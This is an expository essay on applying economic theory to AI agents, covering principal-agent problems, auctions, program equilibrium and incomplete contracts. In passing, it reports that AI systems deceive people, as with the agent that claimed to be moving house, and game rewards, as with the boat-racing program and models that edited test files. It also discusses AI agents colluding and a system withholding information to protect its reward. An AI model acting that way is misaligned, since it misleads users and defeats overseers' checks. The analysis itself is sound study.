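# Economic models of AI agents and what they imply for safety

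## Economic ideas needed to discuss AI agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as searching, negotiating or paying. Economists have long studied how self-interested parties behave, how to delegate a task to someone whose aims may differ, and how to set rules so that many separate choices produce a good result. Whether this theory applies to software is an open question. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how well models of human beings predict what artificial agents will do, alone and together, and they do not accept that relabelling the old models is enough.

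A person might ask an AI agent to buy a used bicycle for up to $100. Something very close to this happened in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the AI company's employees let versions of its model Claude trade their belongings for a week, with a budget of $100 each and no human sign-off on any deal. One agent posted that it was looking for any kind of bike and had up to $100 to spend. A colleague's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they settled at $65.

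The buyer's preferences are a ranking of possible results. For example, the buyer may prefer this bicycle at $65 to no bicycle, and no bicycle to this one at $95. Utility is a number that economists attach to each result so that preferred results get higher numbers. If the buyer would pay at most $90 for the folding bike, buying it at $65 leaves the buyer $25 better off, and we can use that gain as the measure of utility here. A rational agent makes the best available decisions given its preferences and beliefs. Its choices must be consistent, but its preferences can be unusual, so a rational buyer could prefer a rusty bicycle to a sound one. A buyer who refuses the folding bike at $65 and takes it an hour later at $75, having learned nothing in between, is inconsistent and therefore not rational. Since nobody can see preferences directly, economists often infer them from choices rather than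 statements, and call the result revealed preference.

The buyer is also a principal, the party that delegates a task. The AI agent is an agent in the older economic sense, the party (human or software) that carries out the task. Hidden action is something the agent does that the principal cannot observe, and economists also call the resulting problem moral hazard. The buyer receives a bicycle and a receipt but cannot tell whether the AI agent compared forty listings or took the first. Software can log every step, but the action stays about as hidden if nobody reads the log. Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal does not. For example, an AI agent that has read the forty listings knows that similar bicycles sell for $50. Principals may also not notice how well their agents serve them. When a smaller Claude model did the selling in a parallel run of the same market,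 the same buyer got the same folding bike for only $38. Yet participants rated the weaker and stronger models' deals as equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the even point.

An incomplete contract is an agreement, or a training objective, that does not say what should happen in every situation. An instruction to buy "a used bicycle for up to $100" does not tell an agent what to do about a far better bicycle at $105, a frame two sizes too small, or a seller with no proof of ownership. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on how AI agents may change digital markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can miss what the principal wants. The principal may be unable to state their preferences in full, and the agent may misread the preferences that were stated. They expect the difficulty to grow with the number of things the principal cares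 about, so that selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one. The seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while the buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things.

The remaining ideas apply only when there is more than one buyer. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. If the AI agent writes to two hundred sellers to buy one bicycle, its principal pays almost nothing for the extra messages, but 199 sellers spend time answering without making a sale.

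An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own, but it need not be a good outcome. Suppose that every seller's AI agent asks double the lowest price it will accept, and every buyer's AI agent offers half the asking price. A seller who will accept $65 and asks for $65 gets an offer of $32.50. A buyer who pays that seller's usual asking price of $130 spends twice what the seller would have accepted. Nobody gains by stopping alone, though they would all save time if they stopped together.

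Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. For example, the marketplace could collect one sealed bid from each interested buyer and sell the bicycle to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. A buyer's bid then affects whether that buyer wins but not the price they pay if they do, so an AI agent does best to bid exactly what the bicycle is worth to its principal. In Project Deal, where agents haggled freely, the AI agent that announced its $100 limit in its opening post weakened its bargaining position.

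### How an AI agent comes by its goals

All of this takes the agent's preferences as given. That is usually harmless with a human courier, since one can assume couriers like money and dislike effort. An AI agent's preferences, if it has any, are produced in several stages, and different parties influence each stage.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust the parameters of a neural network (hundreds of billions of numbers in a large model) until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. That objective doesn't involve buying, bargaining or serving anybody, and Hadfield and Koh describe the goal-directed abilities that come out of it as a strange emergent property. A model's output can still reflect the text it was trained on. In Project Deal, an AI agent arranging for an employee to borrow a colleague's dog for the day excused its slow reply by saying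 it had been busy moving to a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the role of a person online.

In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the developer has the model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score is a prediction of how human evaluators would rate the output. In constitutional AI, it reflects how well the output fits a set of principles the developer has written. For some tasks, the designer specifies the reward directly, such as one point for every purchase completed under the limit. All these scores are proxies for what the buyer wants. An AI agent that spends $99 on a wreck earns the same point as one that spends $65 on a sound bicycle. Hadfield and Koh compare the designer to a principal who cannot write a complete contract, and they regard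 the incompleteness as unavoidable.

The builder's own interests may also enter at this stage. Meta offers its AI agent Muse for free and, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), is counting on transaction fees from Muse's checkouts to offset the running costs. A company in that position earns no fee when its AI agent rightly advises against buying, so it has a reason to reward completed purchases, whether or not it acts on it.

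An AI agent gets its instructions after training. The company that deploys it usually adds a system prompt, a standing text that users generally do not see, and the user adds a request. In Project Deal, Anthropic wrote each system prompt from an interview of less than ten minutes. It is unclear how much instructions can change a model's habits after training. Buyers who told their AI agents to bargain hard did not pay measurably less, and sellers who did so got no more after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, whereas the choice of model noticeably affected prices. Anthropic doubts that poor instruction-following explains this, but the experiment involved only 69 volunteers from one office, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

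Even the company that built an AI agent cannot easily tell what goal the agent is pursuing. The company knows the reward it specified and the prompt it wrote, but it cannot read the goal the network has acquired from the parameters. It has to infer that goal largely from behaviour, much as an economist infers preferences from choices, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. An AI agent buying a bicycle might be pursuing a good bicycle at a low price, any deal that closes under $100, or a purchase report that the buyer will rate highly. In a market full of decent bicycles, these goals lead to nearly the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when every bicycle on offer is bad, and training may have included few cases like that.

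Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI agents are optimisers and that nobody can be sure what they are optimising. In one of their examples, researchers fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) to write security flaws into code. The model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which it had not done before the extra training. Training it on a narrow task had changed its behaviour much more broadly than the researchers had specified.

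### How widely AI agents act in the economy

Few shoppers yet let an AI agent handle a purchase from start to finish. Landymore, citing a New York Times report, writes that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier, so the AI agents' share is roughly one dollar in two thousand. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports that AI agents made under 1% of transactions, although the software company Adobe found that AI-generated traffic to US retail sites rose 91% in a year.

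Much of the confusion about these numbers comes from mixing up visits, influence and orders. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that screens online orders for fraud, counts only orders that an AI agent placed itself. It finds 197 times as many on its network as in the 2025 peak season, mostly because the 2025 figure was close to zero. The growth is still real, and it is recent. Muse, which Meta introduced only in September 2026, accounted for 53% of these orders in the last week of November.

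Firms have gone further than shoppers in using AI agents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue say they are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures may be too high. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Bureau's own business survey up to October 2026 and found that 40.7% of US firms with 250 or more employees had recently used AI of any kind, a category far wider than AI agents. The two surveys cover different firms, so they do not strictly conflict, but the share of US firms of that size using AI agents cannot be higher than the Census figure. For now, AI agents seem to raise problems of delegation inside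 organisations more often than problems of markets in which they trade with one another.

### Predictable behaviour and wanted behaviour

The shoppers' caution has some basis. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which the card company Visa sent 22 AI agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many of the agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

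A failure rate like this doesn't show whether the AI agents were erratic or reliably did the wrong thing. People often confuse these two problems, but they need separate tests. An AI agent is predictable if someone who knows the situation can forecast what it will do. Rationality can make an agent predictable, since its choices are easy to forecast if they are consistent and its preferences are known. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its principals want. Shahidi and colleagues treat rationality and alignment as separate aims for a designer, and they include in alignment both learning the principal's preferences and acting on them. In the textbook principal-agent problem, the preferences are already known, so only the second task remains.

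An AI agent that always buys the first listing under $100 is predictable but serves its principal badly. Another agent might care about exactly what the buyer cares about and still misread one listing in ten. One participant in Project Deal received the same snowboard he already owned. This was a nearly perfect prediction of his taste, and Anthropic found it uncanny, but he probably would not have bought the snowboard himself.

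Predictability can still be useful in a misaligned AI agent. A buyer who knows that the agent always spends up to the limit can set the limit at $70. But a foreseeable bias that one buyer can manage may do more damage to a whole market than a great deal of random error if many agents share it. Hadfield and Koh point out that if AI agents make independent mistakes that average out to zero, in a market so large that no single buyer moves the price, prices still reflect what people want. If the agents all lean the same way, say towards one marketplace, prices can drift away from what people want. Tests of consistent choice can show that a model has something like stable preferences, but not whether those preferences match its principal's.

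### Four views

Writers who apply economics to AI agents, or warn against doing so, hold roughly four views, and the same person can hold more than one. Some, including the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman, think that AI agents fit economic theory better than people do. Others see misalignment as a kind of incentive and contract problem that economists already know, including the agency rent, which is the extra an agent gets, beyond the least it would accept, because the principal cannot fully monitor it. A third group argues that well-designed markets and institutions can make AI agents safer. The fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that economic models leave out the greatest dangers. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI agents choose consistently enough to be modeled as rational, and whether contracts still work when an AI agent has options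 that its principal did not foresee. Competing AI agents might keep each other in check, or they might collude, which means keeping results better for themselves than competition would, with or without an explicit agreement. Writers also disagree about whether agent markets, in which AI agents search, bargain or trade on behalf of people or firms, serve those people or firms, and whether AI safety researchers have neglected economics.

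## The view that AI agents fit economic theory better than people do

Economic theories assume a person, called homo economicus, who always picks the best available option. Decades of experiments have shown that real people fit this description only loosely. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) argue that AI research is an attempt to build such an agent, which they call machina economicus. An AI researcher starts with an objective, a set of possible actions and some beliefs about the world, then looks for the actions that best serve the objective. If the attempt succeeds, or comes close enough, economic theories may describe machines well even though they describe people badly.

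Varian (1995) made the same point twenty years before Parkes and Wellman, in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*. He accepted the complaint that game theory takes a "hyper-rational" view of human beings, but replied that such a view may suit software, which has far more computing power. The theory could help predict what AI agents will do, and it could guide the design of the rules under which they interact. Parkes and Wellman put much of their hope in the second use, which is probably more reliable because a designer can choose rules under which the best move is easy to find.

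### Why software might be easier to model

Developers produce an AI agent's behaviour by optimisation, whereas an economist who treats a shopper as maximising utility is guessing about a process that nobody designed. In the standard framework for building AI agents, an agent with an incomplete view of the world chooses actions over time to collect reward. Hadfield and Koh point out that this framework is a special case of a decision problem that economists already analyse. In the Harvard SEAS interview *The unintended consequences of rationality*, Parkes cites a two-player form of poker in which researchers have in effect reached perfect play with general-purpose techniques. But an optimised system need not itself be an optimiser, since a network can score well in training through behaviour that fails elsewhere.

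A designer can also choose, at least in principle, what an AI agent wants, whereas anyone who hires a human negotiator has to accept that person's temperament. Bargaining theory suggests delegating to someone less desperate for a deal than oneself, and with software the principal could specify this. Suppose a bicycle is worth $90 to the buyer and $50 to the seller, so a sale creates $40 of gain to divide. A buyer whose agent refuses to pay more than $55 keeps most of it. But if the seller's agent also refuses to accept less than $85, there is no sale and the $40 is lost. Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling this as a two-stage game in which the principals choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain, and they warn that it could become a race to the bottom.

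People get tired, skim and lose interest, and much of behavioural economics studies the consequences. An AI agent can judge the two-hundredth listing by the same standards as the first. The difference is one of degree, since a language model can overlook a detail in the middle of a very long text. Running the agent for longer also costs its owner money, so a limited budget can restrict how much it examines, somewhat as limited attention restricts people.

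Theorists often assume that all buyers in a market are identical because it keeps the algebra manageable. When a million people use the same AI model, the assumption is nearly true, and an economist who understands one copy understands much about the others. Copies with different instructions will still act differently, but they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Experiments with AI agents are also cheap. An economist studying human bidders has to recruit and pay them, and cannot make them forget one round before starting the next. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions for less than $400, with over 5,000 bidders played by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the main experiments, no bidder had any memory of earlier auctions. However, such results concern one model, and developers replace models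 within months, whereas a regularity that economists found in human bidders in 1993 probably still holds.

Finally, other parties may be able to read an AI agent's code. A program can in principle inspect another program and act on what it finds, which allows kinds of commitment that people cannot make to one another. Chosen goals and readable code are the two advantages most particular to software, but also the two that language models have least. A programmer can read a hand-written trading program and work out what it will do, but nobody can work out what a language model will do by reading its few hundred billion parameters.

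### Bidding one's true value

In a second-price auction, bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This auction is a good place to test this because theory gives an exact answer about how to bid. Suppose again that the bicycle is worth $90 to the buyer. The table shows the buyer's gain from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Buyer bids $80 | Buyer bids $90 | Buyer bids $100 |
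|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $85 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $97 | $0 | $0 | −$7 |

Bidding $80 never beats bidding $90, and it forgoes a worthwhile purchase when the best rival bid is $85. Bidding $100 never beats it either, and loses $7 when a rival bids $97. Varian gives a proof that covers every case. Call the buyer's value *v* and the highest rival bid *r*. A buyer who bids *b* has an expected gain of

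Prob(*b* > *r*) × (*v* − *r*).

The buyer wants the probability to be 1 when *v* − *r* is positive and 0 when it is negative, and bidding *v* gives that result in both cases. Bidding one's true value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do.

So the bidder doesn't need to predict how its rivals will bid, as it would in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. In a first-price auction with three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value. A bidder who values the bicycle at $90 would bid $60, which is the right bid only if the other two reason the same way.

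People get even the easier auction wrong. Shah and colleagues report that in a laboratory experiment Kagel and Levin published in 1993, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below it. In a 2017 experiment, Li found that people bid truthfully about half the time and overbid about 40% of the time. People do better when the price rises on a clock and they only have to decide whether to stay in, even though the payment rule is the same. Li attributes this to the clock making the safe choice obvious. If the price is at $60, a buyer with a value of $90 can quit and get nothing, or plan to stay in until $90 and at worst get nothing. With a sealed bid, the buyer has to compare the bids case by case, as in the table.

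Slightly older language models also got it wrong, but mostly in the other direction. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four models from 2024 and 2025 bid for items worth between $0 and $49. All four bid too low on average, by amounts from $0.50 to $5.30. The most common plan was to bid just under value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible in a first-price auction. GPT-4o stated this kind of intention in 66% of its first-price plans and 68% of its second-price plans, so the payment rule made almost no difference to how often it planned this way. When the researchers briefly explained that a bid decides whether you win and not what you pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. The rising clock also reduced the worst model's average underbid from $5.30 to $0.30.

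More capable models come much closer to the theory. Shah and colleagues also ran second-price auctions with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Its bids missed the true value by only 0.2% of the average value when each bidder's value was private and independent of the others', and by 1.4% when the bidders' values tended to be high or low together. When the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a rough estimate of that worth, its bids were 14.8% off the theoretical ones. In the clock auctions, it stated the dominant strategy but never completed the tick-by-tick procedure, so there were no bids to record. Parkes and Wellman's argument predicts roughly this improvement. But the training data includes textbooks that cover the second-price auction, so the model may have recalled the answer instead of working it out. Its good bidding is therefore weak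 evidence that it would choose consistently in unfamiliar settings.

### The revelation principle

A bidder in a second-price auction has no use for cunning. The revelation principle extends this to a very wide class of rules. Suppose that under some set of rules every participant has a dominant strategy. Then a designer can get the same result from rules under which participants simply report their private information, and do best by reporting it truthfully. (The principle also holds for weaker kinds of best play, but this version is the easiest to prove.)

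In the rising-clock auction, a bidder's best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches their value. The auctioneer could instead have each bidder write a value on a form, and a computer would stay in on the bidder's behalf until the price reached that number. Writing a false value would only make the computer play the clock auction badly, so no bidder gains by it. This is the second-price auction. The same substitution works for any other rules of this kind, because the designer can build each participant's best strategy into the mechanism, and lying to the mechanism only makes it play a strategy that is no better.

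Varian thought this matters especially for software. A buying agent needs its owner's maximum price to be useful, but a seller who learns that price can charge exactly that much. People can usually keep their maximum to themselves. Similarly, if a selling agent accepts any offer above its owner's minimum, a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer a cent at a time until the agent accepts. Varian's real example involves people. In 1993 the company Ucom won an Australian satellite-television licence with a bid of A$212 million and defaulted. The next-highest bid was also Ucom's, so it defaulted again, and after several more defaults it paid A$117 million. Under truthful rules, an AI agent can reveal its owner's limit without losing anything, so the Project Deal agent that announced its $100 limit would have done no harm.

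The method also works for several goods. In another of Varian's examples, a seller has three identical units. One buyer values successive units at 10, 8 and 5, and the other at 9, 7 and 6. The division with the highest total value, 27, gives two units to the first buyer and one to the second. Each buyer then pays what their presence costs the other. Without the first buyer, the second would have had all three units, worth 22, instead of one worth 9, so the first buyer pays 13. By the same reasoning, the second pays 5. Neither buyer can gain by misreporting a value.

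All of this assumes that the auctioneer follows the rules. An auctioneer who sees a bid of $90 can invent a rival bid of $89, and the bidder would struggle to prove it. Varian adds that records of past behaviour let sellers estimate what a buyer will pay next time. In the Harvard SEAS interview, Parkes describes internet advertising as the revelation principle in operation, because advertisers tell a search engine their budgets and goals and its algorithms act on their behalf. The search engine also sells the advertising space, so advertisers have to trust it much more than the theorem implies.

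### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which defecting raises a player's own payoff by one and lowers the other player's by two. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
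|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two rational players who meet once both defect. Each gets 1, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get if they both cooperated.

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. Each program picks its player's action and can read the other program's text. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. It needs no repeated play, reputation or court, but a program must be able to serve both as instructions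 to run and as a file to compare, an idea Tennenholtz takes from the mathematician John von Neumann. The identical-copy program had appeared in earlier work, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to McAfee in 1984.

Tennenholtz also proves that, with suitable programs, players can sustain any result of independent play that gives each of them at least what they could get if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. In this game, that minimum is 1. Players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, but also a lopsided deal in which one player always cooperates and the other defects half the time, for average payoffs of 1 and 2.5. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

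The identical-copy program is also very fragile. If one programmer adds a comment to the file, both programs defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a sturdier program, which cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. Without that small probability, two such programs could simulate each other forever. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that work by running their opponents. These programs have the advantage of treating opponents that behave alike in the same way, even if their code differs.

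Another approach uses proof instead of simulation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program will cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. The researchers wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also examined programs with only partial information about each other, such as which company built the opponent, and found that more transparency made more cooperation possible. This is a problem where people rely on AI agents to check one another, because cooperation between those agents amounts to collusion.

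None of this applies directly to today's AI agents. Two copies of a language model could verify that their parameters match, but nobody can yet prove much about how a large network will behave from its parameters alone. A company could also publish one program and run another.

### Predicting prices without data

A market with many participants tests more directly whether economic theory can forecast what software does. In *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2011) analyzed a 2002 tournament in which research teams entered programs that acted as travel agents. In each game, eight programs competed to buy flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets, each for its own eight clients. Flight prices tended to rise, so booking early usually saved money. But two hotels each auctioned 16 rooms per night, and the final prices were unknown until the auctions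 closed. A program that predicted hotel prices badly booked its clients' trips for the wrong days.

Most teams predicted hotel prices by averaging those of past games. A program called ATTac used machine learning to relate prices in past games to features such as the cost of flights. Wellman's own team entered Walverine, which used no past games at all. It assumed that the market would reach competitive equilibrium, the set of prices at which demand equals supply when every buyer takes prices as given, and it calculated those prices with a procedure that the economist Léon Walras devised in the nineteenth century. Start with a guess, work out how many rooms everyone would want at those prices, then raise the price wherever demand exceeds 16 rooms and lower it wherever demand falls short:

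new price = old price + α × (rooms demanded − 16),

where α sets the size of the step. If α is 2 and buyers want 22 rooms at $80, the next guess is $92. Walverine knew its own eight clients' wishes, and it estimated demand from the other 56 using the distribution of preferences in the rules of the game.

Walverine and the better of two versions of ATTac were the most accurate over the 60 semifinal and final games. Walverine was slightly ahead on one measure and ATTac on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Walverine was significantly more accurate than all the remaining programs on both measures. Much of its advantage came from calculating how cheap flights on a given day increase demand for hotels. When the researchers had it predict without flight prices, the average loss from imperfect prediction rose from 38.0 to 47.9 points per client. Another program, *RoxyBot-06*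 (2014), later used a version of the equilibrium approach.

This is a striking success for a simple theory, but it is limited evidence that AI agents fit the theory better than people do. No human traders took part, and the economist Vernon Smith had shown decades earlier that students trading in a classroom can also reach competitive prices. Walverine also had the great advantage of knowing the distribution of clients' preferences, which no real travel agent knows. Despite its accurate predictions, Walverine came fifth of the eight finalists, and the winner, WhiteBear, had started from historical averages.

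### Where software falls short of the theory

Parkes and Wellman do not expect AI agents to become perfectly rational, because computation is finite. An auctioneer dividing three identical units between two buyers has four possibilities to compare, but dividing thirty different items among ten buyers creates 10^30, which would take a computer checking a billion every second about thirty trillion years. Clever algorithms avoid checking them all, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. If the auctioneer settles for an approximate answer, truthful bidding may stop being the best strategy. Parkes told Harvard SEAS that machina economicus may therefore need economic theories of its own. The auction experiments also support this, since correcting for human overbidding would make most of those language models' errors worse.

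Programs that each follow a reasonable rule can also produce an absurd result together. Parkes and Wellman mention a book that interacting bots priced at $23 million. It was *The Making of a Fly*, a biology text that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, and the other's set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule makes some sense if the rival's price stays fixed. Together they raised both prices by about 27% a round, enough to take a $40 book past $23 million in 56 rounds. A rational seller would have noticed long before then that nobody was buying. The episode is a reason to doubt that any given piece of software is rational, but it is weaker evidence against the theory of what rational software would do.

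Their remaining concession is that when an agent has limited ability, rewarding it for exactly what its designer wants does not always get the best results. For example, suppose a shopping agent plans only a few steps ahead and tends to buy from the first page of listings. Its designer may get better bicycles by adding a small reward for opening new listings. The best reward for training then differs from the designer's goal, and a more capable agent trained on the same reward might keep opening listings just to collect it.

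Perfect rationality would not close that gap either. In the Harvard SEAS interview, Parkes imagines an AI car told to get into the city as quickly as possible. The car runs red lights after weighing the chance of getting caught against the time it saves. Economists model human offenders in much the same way and would expect a higher fine or a better camera to change the car's choice.

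## The view that misalignment is a problem of incentives and contracts

A taxi company wants its drivers' trips to be fast and safe. If it pays them only by the trip and sees little of how they drive, it may find that they run red lights. The designer of Parkes's imaginary car is in much the same position. Some writers conclude that getting AI to do what people want is a case of delegation, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades.

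Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made an early and thorough case for this view in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Among people, what a principal rewards normally differs from what it values, and economists ask how to do as well as possible despite this gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI designers to do the same, instead of treating each gap as an engineering mistake.

### What hidden effort costs the principal

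Suppose a task is worth $100 to a principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Without effort from the agent, the task succeeds half the time. Effort costs the agent the equivalent of $10 and raises the chance of success to 80%. This adds $30 of expected value, so the two parties together gain $20. If the principal can observe the agent's effort, it can pay the agent $10 for making that effort and keep $70 on average.

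If the principal sees only whether the task succeeded, pay has to depend on success. Let *w* be the pay for success, and suppose that pay cannot go below zero, so the agent gets nothing for a failure. The agent will make the effort only if

0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 0.5*w*,

which means that *w* must be at least 10/0.3, or about $33.30. An agent that works then expects $26.70 in pay, and after the cost of effort it has about $16.70 left. This is the agency rent. With nothing better to do, the agent would have accepted an arrangement that left it with zero.

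| Arrangement | Principal expects | Agent expects, net of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Effort visible, $10 paid for it | $70 | $0 |
| Effort hidden, $33.30 paid on success | $53.30 | $16.70 |
| No pay, no effort | $50 | $0 |
| Effort hidden, $33.30 paid on success, agent charged $16.70 in advance | $70 | $0 |

The rent itself only moves money from one party to the other, but having to pay it can prevent useful work. If effort cost $12, the principal would have to pay $40 for success and would keep only $48 on average. It would do better to pay nothing and accept a 50% chance of success, worth $50 on average, even though effort would add $30 in expected value at a cost of $12.

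The rent requires both hidden action and limited liability, which is a limit on how much the agent can lose. The last row of the table shows what happens without that limit. The agent has paid the $16.70 whether or not it works, so its choice about effort doesn't change, but on average it now only covers its costs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a more drastic version, in which the principal sells the whole project to the agent. An agent that pays $70 for the project and keeps the $100 if it succeeds has every reason to work, but it must have $70 to lose and must not mind the risk. Limited liability rules out both the $16.70 payment and the sale.

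In general, the rent equals the cost of effort times the chance of success without effort, divided by the amount that effort raises that chance. The agent's intelligence does not appear in the formula, and the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have disagreed about how reassuring that is. The example allows the agent only two actions, whereas an AI agent may have options that its principal did not foresee.

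### A reward function as an incomplete contract

The example assumes that everyone can recognise success. In practice, defining success is often harder than rewarding it. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle the targets that gave points, and never finished the race.

Lawyers and economists would say that the reward function was an incomplete contract. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a buyer orders 100 pounds of peas for $200, for delivery next Tuesday. Even this seemingly complete contract doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

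Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate, or to let a judge decide, once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that each of these reasons has a counterpart in AI design. A designer may overlook a side effect, run out of time, have no technique for teaching some goal, or plan to revise the reward later. People also keep quiet about a gap when mentioning it would give away something valuable. That reason applies less well to AI, since designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward, although a more advanced system might withhold information to stop people from changing its reward.

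The more original part of their argument is that human contracts work tolerably well because penalties, reputation, social norms and courts fill the gaps in them, and a robot has none of these. They borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. One day there is a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human porter on the same terms would walk around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The porter knows that the employer could dock the pay, that other employers might hear about it, and that breaking things is embarrassing. If the porter and the employer disagree about who should pay for the vase, a court can decide what their agreement implied.

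Writing the norms into the robot would not solve the problem, because there are too many of them and they depend on circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase is acceptable, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that condemnation against an action, somewhat as people do when they feel guilt.

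Large language models have made predicting what people would condemn look much easier than it did in 2018. They can usually explain why one should not knock over a vase. It is harder to make a system weigh that condemnation when it chooses what to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that outside penalties such as damages are difficult to transfer to AI, so they turn to an internal penalty. But an internal penalty is another term in the reward, and the designer who left the vase out of the original reward would have to specify this term too.

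They also suggest an AI version of selling the project to the agent, which is to reward a system for the wider results of its work. A program that tags photographs on a social network could earn reward for the size of the network and lose it for bad press. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, it probably hurt the company on most such measures, even though no one had written a rule against that error. However, a single program has little effect on the size of a network, so this reward would be a very noisy guide to what the program should do differently.

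### When the principal can measure only part of the work

When a reward leaves out part of what matters, rewarding the measurable part more strongly can make things worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. A bonus makes teachers work harder, but it also shifts their time toward test preparation and away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

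If the measurement is exact, or the teacher does not mind risk, their result for the best bonus comes down to

best bonus = value of measured work − (displacement × value of unmeasured work),

where displacement is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra hour of measured work. Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth $10 to the school, and an extra hour of creative teaching is worth $12. If an hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of creative teaching, the best bonus is $4 an hour. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is minus $2, so the school should penalise good scores. Teachers could then profit by letting scores fall, so in practice the school should pay no bonus at all.

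Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for the case where a homeowner can measure how punctual a builder is but not how careful. If the job is worthless without some care, a fixed wage beats any bonus for finishing on time, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk. Unlike earlier models, the proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive, and that up to that point they don't mind how they divide it among their tasks.

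An AI developer who takes this advice has to leave a task out of reinforcement learning, or stop the training early, and rely on the model's existing habits. This may be wise for some tasks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer of a self-driving car may need to weaken the reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that the much less reliable rewards for cooperating with other drivers have some effect. But the developer gives up capability, and the economic model doesn't cover whether the existing habits are good.

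Strong rewards can also lead agents to tamper with the measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Language models in training have similarly edited the test files that were supposed to check their code.

### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's models

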